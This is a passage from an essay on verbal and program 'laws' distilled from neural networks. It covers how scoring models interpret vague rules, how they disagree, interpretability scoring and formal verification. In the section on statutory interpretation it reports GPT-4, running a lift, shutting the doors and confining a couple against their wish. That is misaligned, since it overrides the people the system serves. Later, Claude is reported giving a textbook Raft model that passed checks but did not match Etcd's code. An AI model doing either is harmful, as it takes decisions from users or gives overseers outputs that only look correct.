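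Layout doesn't help much either. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules, on things like required words and numbers of paragraphs, written as prose, plain text, a formatted list or a table. By 80 rules, no model produced a perfect response in any format. The models could still have been following most of the rules, because a model that follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time would produce a perfect response less than once in 50 attempts, as the bottom row of the table above shows.

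Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, used the simplest kind of rule, which replaces one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could follow 37 or 38 of these rules at once while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could follow only half as many. A Python dictionary can hold a million such rules and apply them without errors. In a 2025 test that Kutomanov reviews, the best of 20 models included 68% of 500 required words in a business report.

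None of these studies tested GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5, and the limits have probably risen since. The tests are also harder than most uses of a verbal law, because the model had to write a text that obeyed every rule at once. A scoring model usually gives one answer per case, and many rules don't apply to that case. The results are most relevant to laws that work as long procedures, in which every step affects the answer.

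A program can combine the conditions in a rule so that the language model doesn't have to. For the X-ray rule, it could query the model separately about whether the image shows an opacity, whether there is visible fluid and whether the heart has an irregular shape, then combine the answers with "and", "or" and "not". Li and colleagues recommend something similar, a programming language whose basic operations are themselves neural networks. Asking one question at a time keeps the other questions from distracting the model, and the program makes the order of the rules and their exceptions explicit. But the model can still get individual questions wrong. If the result depends on 20 answers, each 98% reliable, all 20 will be right only about two thirds of the time.

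## What a vague rule means, and how the scoring model decides

A program that uses a language model to check whether an X-ray shows an opacity gets a definite answer even when the patch is so faint that radiologists would disagree about it. The model decides what counts as an opacity, and every rule written in words leaves some decisions like this to whoever applies it.

### Ambiguity, vagueness, underspecification and open texture

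The rule for Schwettmann and colleagues' word detector was that its output is high for words related to road transport. Whether the rule covers bicycles depends on whether "road transport" means everything that travels by road or only motor traffic. The phrase is ambiguous, which means that it has two distinct readings and each gives a clear answer. The detector's input words can also be ambiguous. For example, "scooter" can mean a small motorcycle or a child's toy.

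A term can still be vague after the reader has chosen one of its meanings. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes the problem of choosing among an ambiguous term's meanings from that of deciding whether a particular case falls under a vague term. Suppose that road transport means vehicles designed for roads. A racing bicycle counts, but a bicycle built for both roads and forest tracks is a borderline case, and no further fact about the bicycle would settle it.

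An underspecified term has a single meaning but leaves out a detail. "Fruit", for example, covers both mangoes and papayas without specifying which. The road-transport rule is underspecified about the size of the output, because "high" fits both 0.98 for a car and 0.54 for a scooter.

Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, found that small language models handle ambiguous words and general words differently. They replaced pairs of words in the training texts with invented words. "Structalade" stood for two unrelated things, structure and marmalade, while "papango" stood for mango and papaya. The trained models represented the unrelated meanings differently depending on context, but kept a general meaning for words like "papango". The experiment covers only single words in very small models, but it suggests that context can help a scoring model interpret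 an ambiguous law and won't supply a detail that the law leaves out.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term open texture in *Verifiability* (1945). A word has open texture if its use is clear in familiar cases but nobody has settled what to do in unforeseen ones. Chemists have good tests for gold, but they have no rule for a substance that passes all of them and also gives off a new kind of radiation. Waismann thought a more precise definition could remove vagueness but not open texture, because nobody can foresee every case.

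The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took up the idea in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but in an earlier essay he had asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart argued that the words don't determine the answer in such cases, so a judge has to choose one.

A distilled law has open texture, meaning that its wording doesn't settle how it applies to unfamiliar inputs, such as "flying car" for the road-transport rule. The detector returns a number for any word, but the scoring model has to choose an answer that the law doesn't contain, and that choice affects the law's measured fidelity.

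### The text and its reader

A verbal law makes no prediction until something applies it. Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, make this explicit in a study of how language models find rules from examples. They write $h$ for the text of a rule and $x$ for a case, and add an interpreter $I$ that turns the text into a function:

$$\hat{y} = I(h)(x)$$

For a program, $I$ is fixed. For a verbal law, $I$ is a person or a scoring model, so the law's fidelity to a network $f_N$ depends on both the text and its interpreter:

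$$\text{fidelity}(h, I) = \Pr\left[I(h)(x) = f_N(x)\right]$$

Suppose that three scoring models apply the road-transport rule to the words car, bus, motorcycle, scooter, bicycle, train and boat, and that an output above 0.5 counts as high. All three correctly predict a high output for the first three words and a low output for the last two. They differ on the scooter and the bicycle:

| How the scoring model reads the rule | Scooter | Bicycle | Fidelity |
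|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that travels by road | high | high | 6 of 7 |
| Motor traffic, with "scooter" as a small motorcycle | high | low | 7 of 7 |
| Motor traffic, with "scooter" as a toy | low | low | 6 of 7 |
| The detector's actual outputs | high (0.54) | low (0.41) | |

The text and the network are the same in every row, so a report of the rule's fidelity has to name the scoring model. Equal scores can also come from different readings of the rule. The scoring models in the first and third rows each get six words right but give different answers for both the scooter and the bicycle.

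### Five models and 56 rules

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) studies how much language models differ when they apply the same rule. It opens with a conversation in which GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a reported virus outbreak. GPT-4 shut the doors and kept the couple inside, on the grounds that confinement would harm them less than the virus.

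For the main experiment, the researchers adapted 56 rules from the principles that Anthropic published for training its model Claude, and phrased each as a requirement beginning "Your response must". Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, acted as judges. Each judge read one rule and a real exchange between a user and a chatbot, then gave a yes-or-no answer on whether the chatbot's response complied. The judges always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling did not cause the disagreements.

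He and colleagues measured disagreement with entropy. If $P(y)$ is the share of judges who give the verdict $y$, then

$$D = -\sum_{y} P(y)\,\log_2 P(y)$$

When all five agree, $D$ is 0. When they split four to one, it is

$$-(0.8\log_2 0.8 + 0.2\log_2 0.2) \approx 0.258 + 0.464 = 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

and when they split three to two, it is

$$-(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.4\log_2 0.4) \approx 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.97 \text{ bits}$$

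This is the highest value that five judges can reach with two possible verdicts.

On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the exchanges. The judges disagreed in 86% of exchanges on a rule that requires a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and in 94% on one that requires it to clearly recognize a right to equality and fair treatment. They disagreed in only 24% of exchanges on a rule about opposing torture and slavery, and in 21% on one about respecting freedom of thought and religion.

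Five judges tossing coins would also disagree 94% of the time, with an average entropy of 0.83, close to the equality rule's 0.81. But the models weren't necessarily guessing, because judges that consistently follow different readings of the rule would also produce a high entropy. Most conversations have nothing to do with equality, so a strict judge can fail a recipe for not recognizing the right, while a lenient judge can pass it because it doesn't conflict with the right. At least one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, was consistent. When it applied the equality rule under different instructions for reading it, its verdicts hardly changed, with an entropy of at most 0.03.

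The researchers also tested how the models read rules by default. They picked cases in which a broad reading, guided by a rule's purpose, and a narrow reading, guided by its literal words, led to opposite verdicts, and checked which reading matched the verdict a model gave without instructions. All five models leaned towards broad readings on average, but most leaned towards narrow ones on certain rules, including one about avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism. When the reading is left open, the verdict therefore depends on the model's own default.

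### Prescribing a reading and rewriting the rule

One remedy is to tell every judge how to read the rule. He and colleagues wrote 12 such instructions based on *Reading Law* (2012), in which Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner set out principles for interpreting legal texts. One instruction says to apply general words generally. Another says to treat a list as complete, so that anything missing from it falls outside the rule. The researchers tried all 12 on the five rules that had divided the judges most, using 5,000 exchanges. The table gives the average entropy:

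| The response must | No instruction | Broad reading | Best of the 12 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The best instruction for each rule removed about a quarter to a third of the disagreement. But no single instruction was best for every rule, and some slightly increased disagreement, as the broad reading did for the rule about human control. Anyone who wants to prescribe a reading therefore has to test several on each rule.

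The other remedy is to rewrite the rule until different readings lead to the same verdict. He and colleagues tried this on the five rules whose verdicts depended most on the reading. They used only one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, and had it apply each rule under all 12 instructions. A smaller model proposed new wordings. In the more successful version, the researchers trained this model with a reward for wordings that reduced disagreement and stayed close to the original. On exchanges not used in training, the best revisions lowered the entropy from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

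Seven people checked whether the revisions had changed the rules' meaning. Most saw no substantial change in the revisions the researchers selected. The version without training did worse. It turned a rule about minimizing long-term risks for humanity into a demand for an original song or rhyme that teaches positive behaviour. That requirement is easy to check but has little to do with the original rule.

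Even a selected revision can be easier to satisfy than the original. For example, the rule that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture became a rule that it must not "promote or condone" it. A response that doesn't mention torture, such as a recipe, clearly satisfies the new rule but arguably fails the old one. A rule that every response satisfies has an entropy of zero, so some of the improvement may have come from making the rules easier to satisfy.

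Agreement within one model also doesn't guarantee agreement between models. The equality rule caused almost no disagreement between readings in Qwen2.5-32B but a great deal among the five judges. The rewritten rules could have the same problem.

All 56 rules prescribe how a chatbot should behave, so no independent fact makes one verdict correct. The reader of a distilled law, however, can compare each reading with the teacher's outputs. If changing "road transport" to "motor traffic on roads" improves the predictions, the change in meaning is welcome, because the network has no intention that the new wording could misrepresent.

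Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, built a system for handling descriptions such as "original", which for an essay can mean new ideas, an unusual style or an unusual structure. They call a description softer the more valid interpretations it allows, and people in their study broadly agreed on which descriptions were softer. When a description is too soft, the system asks the user what they mean, then turns the clarified description into Python functions. The system could be adapted for distillation by using the teacher's outputs in place of the user's answers. Researchers would write a function for each interpretation and keep the one that best matches the teacher on new inputs.

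### Rescoring descriptions of a network

More direct evidence comes from descriptions of a network's parts. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's internal activity into many features, each active on only a few inputs. One language model describes when a feature is active, and another uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other texts. These descriptions are verbal laws in the sense used here, although each covers only one feature.

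*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that larger models get higher scores on average from the same descriptions. A description can therefore seem better just because a stronger model scored it. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) compared two scoring models on ordinary web text. Predictions from Jev, a commercial model, had an average correlation of 0.331 with the features' actual activity, compared with 0.194 for an open model with 8 billion parameters. The two models produce their predictions in different ways, so the gap doesn't come only from how they understand the descriptions.

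Rewording a description can matter much less. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, kept Gemini Flash as the scoring model and changed other parts of the procedure one at a time. They measured the reliability of the scores with the intraclass correlation,

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

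Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variation due to lasting differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variation in a single feature's score when the procedure changes. A value near 1 means that changing the procedure hardly affects the scores, and a value near 0 means that almost none of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between features.

They used four tests. In simulation, the scoring model predicts a feature's activity on each word or part of a word. In detection, it judges whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether marked words fit the description. In purity, it rates how well passages fit the description, and the score is high if the feature is most active on those that fit. For features from Apertus-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

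| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wording of the description | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| The model that wrote the description | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| The random sample of passages | −0.05 | 0.07 | 0.16 | −0.08 |

The results for Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, were similar. In simulation and detection, a paraphrase barely affected the scores, while a new sample of passages changed them almost completely. Fuzzing was unreliable whatever changed, which van der Ben and colleagues took as a sign that it responds to surface wording. These results don't cover a change of scoring model. A stable score can also hide changes in individual predictions, as the scooter and the bicycle illustrate.

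A low score alone doesn't show what caused it either. The description may be wrong, the scoring model may have misinterpreted it, or the feature may respond to several unrelated things. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four separate measures to find out why a description and a feature don't match.

### Mistakes in applying a clear rule

Two scoring models can give different answers because they interpret a law differently or because one of them makes a mistake. For example, excluding bicycles from "road transport" is one way to interpret the term, but excluding cars is a mistake.

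In 2023, Qiu and colleagues found a clear case of the second problem. They gave GPT-4 a few commands in invented words, such as "dax", each translated into a sequence of colours, and asked for the translation rules. GPT-4 wrote the rules as a formal grammar and improved them after feedback. When a parser applied the grammars, it translated every new command correctly in more than 80% of the tasks. When GPT-4 applied the same grammars itself, this fell to almost zero. Asking it to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several attempts, didn't close the gap. A formal grammar has no vague terms, so GPT-4's errors weren't different but reasonable readings of the rules.

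Newer models apply rules much better. Grok-4 applied English instructions well enough for Berman's system to solve most of the original ARC puzzles. But Vasileva's tests show that mistakes still accumulate when there are many rules, even with GPT-5.5. Some of her instructions, such as to use a given word, left little room for interpretation.

Mistakes may also have caused some of the disagreement that He and colleagues measured. Their judges were fairly small models and had to answer without explaining their reasons. The entropy does not distinguish a mistaken verdict from a different reading.

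Researchers can separate the scoring model's mistakes from ambiguity in the rule by mixing clear cases with the uncertain ones. If the model is wrong about cars and boats 5% of the time, it will probably make at least as many mistakes on harder words, so mistakes alone could explain disagreements at about that rate. A stronger model, or one with more time to reason, should also make fewer mistakes. It won't remove an ambiguity, because "road transport" will still have two possible readings.

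### Ambiguity collapse

Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that agreement between models can be a problem too. They call it ambiguity collapse when a language model gives a single answer about a term with several legitimate interpretations, bypassing the people who would otherwise have debated it. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that a new law prohibited because they depict "sex acts". A plain yes or no hides that the Bible is a borderline case. In an American insurance case, a judge asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". It gave a confident yes to some prompts and a no to others.

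People and institutions also decide what vague terms mean all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons for treating language models differently. A single model's choices affect a huge number of people. Users often take its answer as final, whereas they might treat a person's answer as the start of a discussion. Courts and agencies, by contrast, usually follow a known procedure and give reasons that others can challenge.

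They therefore criticize He and colleagues for treating disagreement between judges as noise to remove. If reasonable people disagree about what benefits humanity, a panel of models that always agreed would falsely suggest that the question has one correct answer. On this view, rewriting a rule until the models agree can make it harder to notice that people don't.

The argument is weaker for a distilled law. The detector's output for "bicycle" is 0.41 whatever anyone thinks about bicycles, so nobody needs to deliberate about which reading predicts it better. But a hidden choice of reading can still mislead people who use the law. Suppose a scoring model applies Xiao and colleagues' rule about "substantial" opacities and the rule scores well. A doctor who draws the line elsewhere will get different results from the same sentence, and won't be able to tell why from the sentence or the score.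 The argument applies more fully when the law contains a contested term. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research showing that language models differ in their implicit definitions of "hate speech", the subject of Madras and colleagues' prompts.

One remedy they discuss comes from content moderation. A language model judges each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system treats the post as borderline and sends it to the people who write the policy.

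A researcher could test a distilled law in the same way and treat it as making no prediction in borderline cases. In the example with seven words, the three readings agree on five, and all five predictions are correct. The researcher could then report that the law covers 71% of the words, with a fidelity of 100% on those. This is more informative than a fidelity of 86% or 100% that depends on an unstated reading.

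Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that models could compare a new case with decided ones, as judges do in common-law systems. For a distilled law, the decided cases would be examples of the teacher's outputs. Adding "scooters are just above the line and bicycles just below it" makes the road-transport rule longer but gives any reader a better idea of where the line is.

### Whether an opaque reader defeats the purpose

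This raises an objection to verbal laws in general. Suppose someone distils a medical network into a paragraph, which a language model with a thousand times as many weights then applies to patients. Nobody can read the larger model's weights either, so to predict what the law implies for a new patient, people still have to run a network they don't understand. A formula or a short program avoids this problem because a person can follow each step.

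One defense of verbal laws is that the scoring model supplies general knowledge of language, while the paragraph supplies what is special about the teacher. This defense works only in cases where the knowledge is divided that way. With Xiao and colleagues' rule that just named the digits 4 and 9, most of the useful knowledge was in the scoring model.

Researchers can check whether a scoring model uses the written law by removing it or replacing it with a wrong one. When Chen shuffled the descriptions of features, Jev's correlation fell from 0.331 to 0.013 and the open model's fell from 0.194 to 0.019, so both had been using the text. The check matters because a test can contain other clues. In one widely used set of fuzzing tests, Chen found that answering yes whenever the middle word was marked, without using the description, was 97.9% accurate, while the language models averaged 83.8%.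 (The original marks were missing, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code.) The language models showed little sign of using this shortcut, but only a few test items could have revealed it.

Another partial answer is to freeze the scoring model by fixing its weights, its instructions and its way of choosing answers. The text and the model then form a single function that others can run to reproduce the result, as long as the model remains available. But freezing the model doesn't make the function readable, and any errors in interpreting the text will recur on every run.

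A weaker scoring model provides better evidence about the text. If a small model contains little information about the subject and predicts well only when given the law, the missing information probably came from the law. Watts and Cui's results suggest this, since the small model Qwen3.5-9B improved about as much with the robot rulebook as Claude did. But weaker models also make more mistakes, so a good law can get a poor score.

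People can also apply the law. Their brains are no more readable than a network's weights, but this matters less if the purpose is to give people knowledge they can use, such as a rule that a radiologist can apply without the language model. Human scorers are slow, and they also disagree about borderline cases. In practice, they could check a sample of the scoring model's decisions, especially where paraphrasing the law changes the answer.

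Researchers can also compare several scoring models. If models from different developers make the same predictions from a text, its meaning probably doesn't depend on the quirks of any one model. This evidence is weaker when the models aren't independent. Many models learned from similar texts and may share a misreading, and models trained together could even agree on meanings that no outsider would find in the words. A panel that includes people, or models with different training, is less likely to agree for these reasons.

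## How a rule in each medium is checked

A distilled law can make a wrong prediction for three reasons. Take the rule that the word detector's output is high for words related to road transport, and the input "bicycle". Someone has to decide whether the rule covers bicycles (interpretation) and apply it without slips (application), and the prediction has to match the detector's actual output of 0.41 (fidelity). Mistakes can also hide each other. For example, a scoring model that wrongly treats bicycles as banned from roads will correctly predict a low output.

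A machine can interpret and apply a rule written as a formula or program. In *Escaping the Quicksand*, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026) argue that software engineers should use this advantage more. They call a specification "executable as a test oracle" if a computer can use it to decide whether an observed behaviour is allowed. Engineers can't run a prose specification, so they have to derive the expected result of each test by hand, and contradictions can survive for decades. One part of GCC, a widely used compiler, treats the address of a piece of data as a plain number, while another part also takes into account where the address came from. These treatments are incompatible, and Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod blame the lack of a precise specification.

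A language model can now apply a rule written in prose to any number of test cases, but the results then depend on how that model interprets and applies the rule, and models disagree about vague rules. The systems that run code can be faulty too. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how random tests of a compression program that had been proved correct exposed a memory error in the runtime, the software that runs Lean programs. Such faults are rare, and engineers can fix each one for all programs at once.

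Fidelity is harder to check in any medium. Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *CodeARC*, define success at copying a hidden function $f^*$ as

$$\hat f(x) = f^*(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{X}$$

and point out that no algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs. A trained network with a fixed number of inputs is a simpler object than a program in general, so exact answers are sometimes possible. The MONK-3 problem that Leandro used has only 432 possible cases, and a computer can compare a rule with a network on all of them. But a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels already has $2^{784}$ versions, or about $10^{236}$. Michaud and colleagues' proof that their extracted program adds any two binary numbers doesn't settle fidelity either, since it doesn't prove that the network adds numbers of every length.

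Researchers therefore usually test a sample. If a law disagrees with its teacher on a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs, the chance that $n$ random tests all miss the disagreement is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If a rule disagrees with the trained model on one input in 1,000, then 1,000 random tests will miss the disagreement 37% of the time, and 3,000 will miss it 5% of the time. The calculation is the same whether the rule is written as a sentence or a program. Programs are easier to test, because a computer can run them on millions of inputs with little compute, though each test also requires running the trained model.

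### The same functions scored as code and as words

FIND contains the clearest side-by-side comparison of natural language and programs. For each of its 1,000 functions on strings of letters, a language model ran the hidden function on inputs of its choice, then used the results to write both an English description and a Python program.

Schwettmann and colleagues tested programs and natural-language descriptions differently. They ran each program on ten strings and counted an output as correct only if it exactly matched the true function's. For each description, they gave a scoring model three input–output pairs, one from the true function and two from other functions, and asked it which pair fit the description. They did this with ten sets of pairs per function, and guessing would pick the right pair a third of the time.

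| Model that investigated | Code, exact match | Language, choice of three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23% | 82% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13% | 66% |
| Llama-2-70b | 1% | 33% |
| Llama-2-13b | 0% | 33% |

The Llama-2 models often made up outputs without running the function. Their descriptions scored 33% anyway, which is what guessing would give. GPT-4's 82% also includes some luck. If the scoring model knew the answer in a share $k$ of cases and guessed in the rest, then

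$$k + \frac{1-k}{3} = 0.82$$

and $k$ is 73%. That is still far above 23%, so guessing explains only a small part of the gap.

Most of the rest probably comes from how little the choice of three demands. Suppose that a function reverses a word and then replaces every "a" with "b", and that the investigating model notices only the reversal. Its program turns "apple" into "elppa". The true output is "elppb", so the program fails. The scoring model reads "reverses the word" and might have to choose among these pairs:

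| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| apple | elppb |
| apple | APPLE |
| apple | appld |

Only the first pair resembles a reversal, so the description passes. The program would also pass this test if a computer picked the pair closest to its output, and the description would fail the exact test if a scoring model had to write out the result. Schwettmann and colleagues report neither comparison, so the scores of 23% and 82% can't show which medium recorded the functions better. Some of GPT-4's programs may also have contained coding mistakes that its descriptions did not, but the scores don't show how many.

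Tests of code can be forgiving as well. For functions on numbers, FIND compares the true function $f$ with the program's function $g$ by

$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^2\big]}$$

and counts anything below 0.1 as a success. Over the whole numbers from −128 to 128, GPT-4's program for the tanh function has a value of about 0.04, so it passes despite its misplaced drop.

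### Exceptions that tests miss

Some FIND functions have an exception. One maps each country to its capital but returns "undefined" for countries in South America. GPT-4 and the other models almost always described these functions as if they had no exception. Their descriptions still scored slightly higher, on average, than descriptions of functions without exceptions. Only two of the ten test cases covered the exception, and even in those, "Peru, undefined" may look like a better fit for a rule about capitals than an unrelated pair such as "ruby, red".

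The exceptions are easy to overlook during the investigation too. South America has 12 of the world's roughly 195 countries, so ten countries picked at random include none of them about half the time. The models also tended to start with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car". GPT-4 was able to recognize the concepts but had not tried the right words. Its score rose from 56% to 89% when Schwettmann and colleagues gave it ten starting words for each concept detector, two of them related to the concept.

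Wei and colleagues tested newer agents on a harder version of this task. Each model could see up to 30 input–output pairs of a hidden Python function, and could twice submit its program to a tool that searched for an input on which the program and the function differed. A program counted as a match if the tool found no such input, which does not prove that the two agree on every input. The best of 18 models, o3-mini, matched 52.7% of 1,114 functions, or 59.5% when it was told the function's name.

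*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave current agents 18 hidden circuits, including processors, image decoders and a motor controller. An agent could send signals to a simulated circuit's pins and read the results, and had six hours to build a circuit that behaved identically. With unlabelled pins, Claude Opus 5.5 passed every hidden test in 14 of 36 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 12. When the agents also received a short description of the circuit's purpose and each pin's role, Opus 5.5 again succeeded 14 times and GPT-6 Astra 16 times. Four other models together passed every hidden test in two of 288 attempts.

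The successful agents found very fine details, such as a circuit's unusual rule for rounding numbers that lie exactly halfway. But 16 of the rebuilt circuits scored above 99% and still failed at least one test. These included all four of GPT-6 Astra's versions of a network controller, which handled ordinary traffic correctly but failed two tests of how the controller answers requests for its address. The agents could have sent every hidden test signal themselves, so the failures came from their choice of experiments rather than a lack of access. Running more experiments alone didn't help, as the number of times an agent used the pins had almost no correlation with its score (−0.10).

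Gou and colleagues conclude that agents need experiments for which competing explanations predict different outputs. If the explanations are programs, a computer can search for such experiments. If they are sentences, a scoring model has to infer the output each one predicts, and an apparent difference may be the model's mistake.

### Descriptions of neurons and features

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI produced the largest early collection of natural-language rules about a network's parts. GPT-4 wrote explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, based on examples of when each neuron was active. To check an explanation, GPT-4 uses it to predict the neuron's activity. The explanation's simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

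Bills and colleagues calculated the score from ten passages. Five contained the neuron's strongest activity and five were random. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show how a bad explanation can do well on such a sample. Imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the explanation "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but the score will reveal this only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance is

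$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

so the explanation will almost always get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues looked directly for errors in the explanations of 300 neurons. These explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8, which only about 0.6% of the neurons reached. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fit an explanation, put them into sentences, and checked whether the neuron was active. To find false negatives, they searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered them. The neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that their explanations covered, and the explanations covered only 50% of the phrases that activated the neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

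Within this group, a higher simulation score did not go with fewer errors (correlation −0.1). All 300 explanations had high scores, and this narrow range weakens the result as evidence against the score.

A description can also match a neuron's activity without showing what the neuron does in the network. To test for this, Huang and colleagues copied activity from one run of the network into another. Suppose a neuron represents years, and the network completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If researchers replace the neuron's activity with its activity from "The year after 2000 is", the network should now answer 2001. Huang and colleagues ran tests of this kind on groups of neurons with similar explanations, using tasks about numbers, verbs, times and places.

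Changing neurons chosen by their explanations usually affected the network's answers no more than changing neurons chosen at random, though explanations about numbers did somewhat better. Changing neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect than either, so the network did contain neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the explanations did not identify them. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer. Part of the failure may therefore come from explaining neurons one at a time when the network spreads its knowledge over many.

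The researchers also blamed natural language itself. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", and readers can't tell whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food. They argued that if fixing this meant defining a stricter kind of English, a programming language might be better.

Writing an explanation as a program would make clear what it covers, but wouldn't make it true. For example, a program that lists the seven days of the week is clear but wrong about a neuron that ignores Thursday. The low rates of 64% and 50% mostly reflect poor fidelity, since Huang and colleagues left ambiguous sentences out of their tests. Code did help them with explanations about spelling, though. GPT-3.5 was bad at deciding which words had a given spelling, so they used short pattern-matching programs instead.

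Later work has moved to features from sparse autoencoders, but van der Ben and colleagues' results show that the choice of test passages remains a problem. FADE (Puri et al., 2025) tests a feature's causal effect separately, by changing the feature's activity and checking whether the described concept appears more often in the network's output.

Researchers have also let language models run their own experiments on a network's components instead of explaining a fixed set of examples. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares such an agent with a system that writes its explanations in one pass, and scores both by how well they reproduce human analyses. The agent used its tools 14 times per component on average and scored about as well as the one-pass system. The paper reports that this scoring method has important limitations. For one, it treats the human analysis as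 the right answer, so an agent could lose points for noticing something the analysts missed.

### What a proof about a program covers

Formal verification can establish more than testing because it proves that a property holds for every input. An engineer states the property in a formal language, someone writes a proof, and a small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Writing these proofs used to take a huge amount of work. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) mention seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code that took experts years to verify.

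Language models have changed how much work a proof takes. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explained that they suit this work because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again, so it doesn't matter if the model writes nonsense. Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

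The proofs concern 239 small test programs that feed inputs to the libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the compiled programs finish without crashing or misusing memory, for inputs under 64 megabytes and in a model of the computer and its operating system. This result makes it more realistic to attach proofs to a distilled program, which is usually far shorter than a software library.

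A program can have many proven properties and still be a bad copy of the function it is meant to reproduce. GPT-4's program for the tanh function never crashes, and its output always lies between 0.7 and 9.7 and never rises as $x$ increases. A proof checker would accept proofs of these properties, and the true function shares them, but a program could have them all and still drop at the wrong value of $x$.

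To prove fidelity, one would have to prove that the law $f_R$ stays within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the network $f_N$:

$$|f_R(x) - f_N(x)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

Proving that a law matches the network on every input in a set $X$ requires a formal definition of $X$ and a formal statement of the network, including all its weights and the way the computer rounds numbers. Defining $X$ is trivial if it contains the whole numbers from −128 to 128, but chest X-rays are a serious obstacle because nobody has a formula that separates them from other grids of pixels. A proof about every possible grid would cover X-rays too, but the law would then have to match the network on random noise, where there is no reason to expect any simple rule to hold.

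Anyone who replaces the network with a simplified formal model still has to check that the model matches the network. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, report that researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that uses a method called Raft to keep copies of its data consistent. Claude returned essentially the model from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. A language model asked to write down what a network has learned could similarly produce the textbook rule for the task, with valid proofs about it, while the network does something else. Tolmach and Klaus recommend running the formal model and the original program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results, which for a network is an ordinary fidelity test.

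Proofs are most useful for requirements that people can state without mentioning the teacher. A hospital might want a guarantee that a risk rule never gives a lower risk for higher blood pressure when everything else is the same. An engineer could prove this for a formula or a program, but a proof for a verbal law would have to include the language model that applies it.

### When the scoring model changes

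A program that scored 95% last year will score 95% again on the same inputs and teacher outputs, as long as a compatible version of the programming language is still available. A verbal law's score may change, because it also depends on the scoring model.

Schwettmann and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. They replaced the investigating model's descriptions with true ones, so that a perfect scoring model would always pick the right pair out of three. These were the results:

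| Scoring model | String functions | Concept detectors | Factual relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 34.5% | 39.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 68.0% | 95.5% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4 | 90.0% | 96.4% | 95.2% |
| Vicuna-13B, trained for this test | 95.6% | 98.1% | 99.8% |

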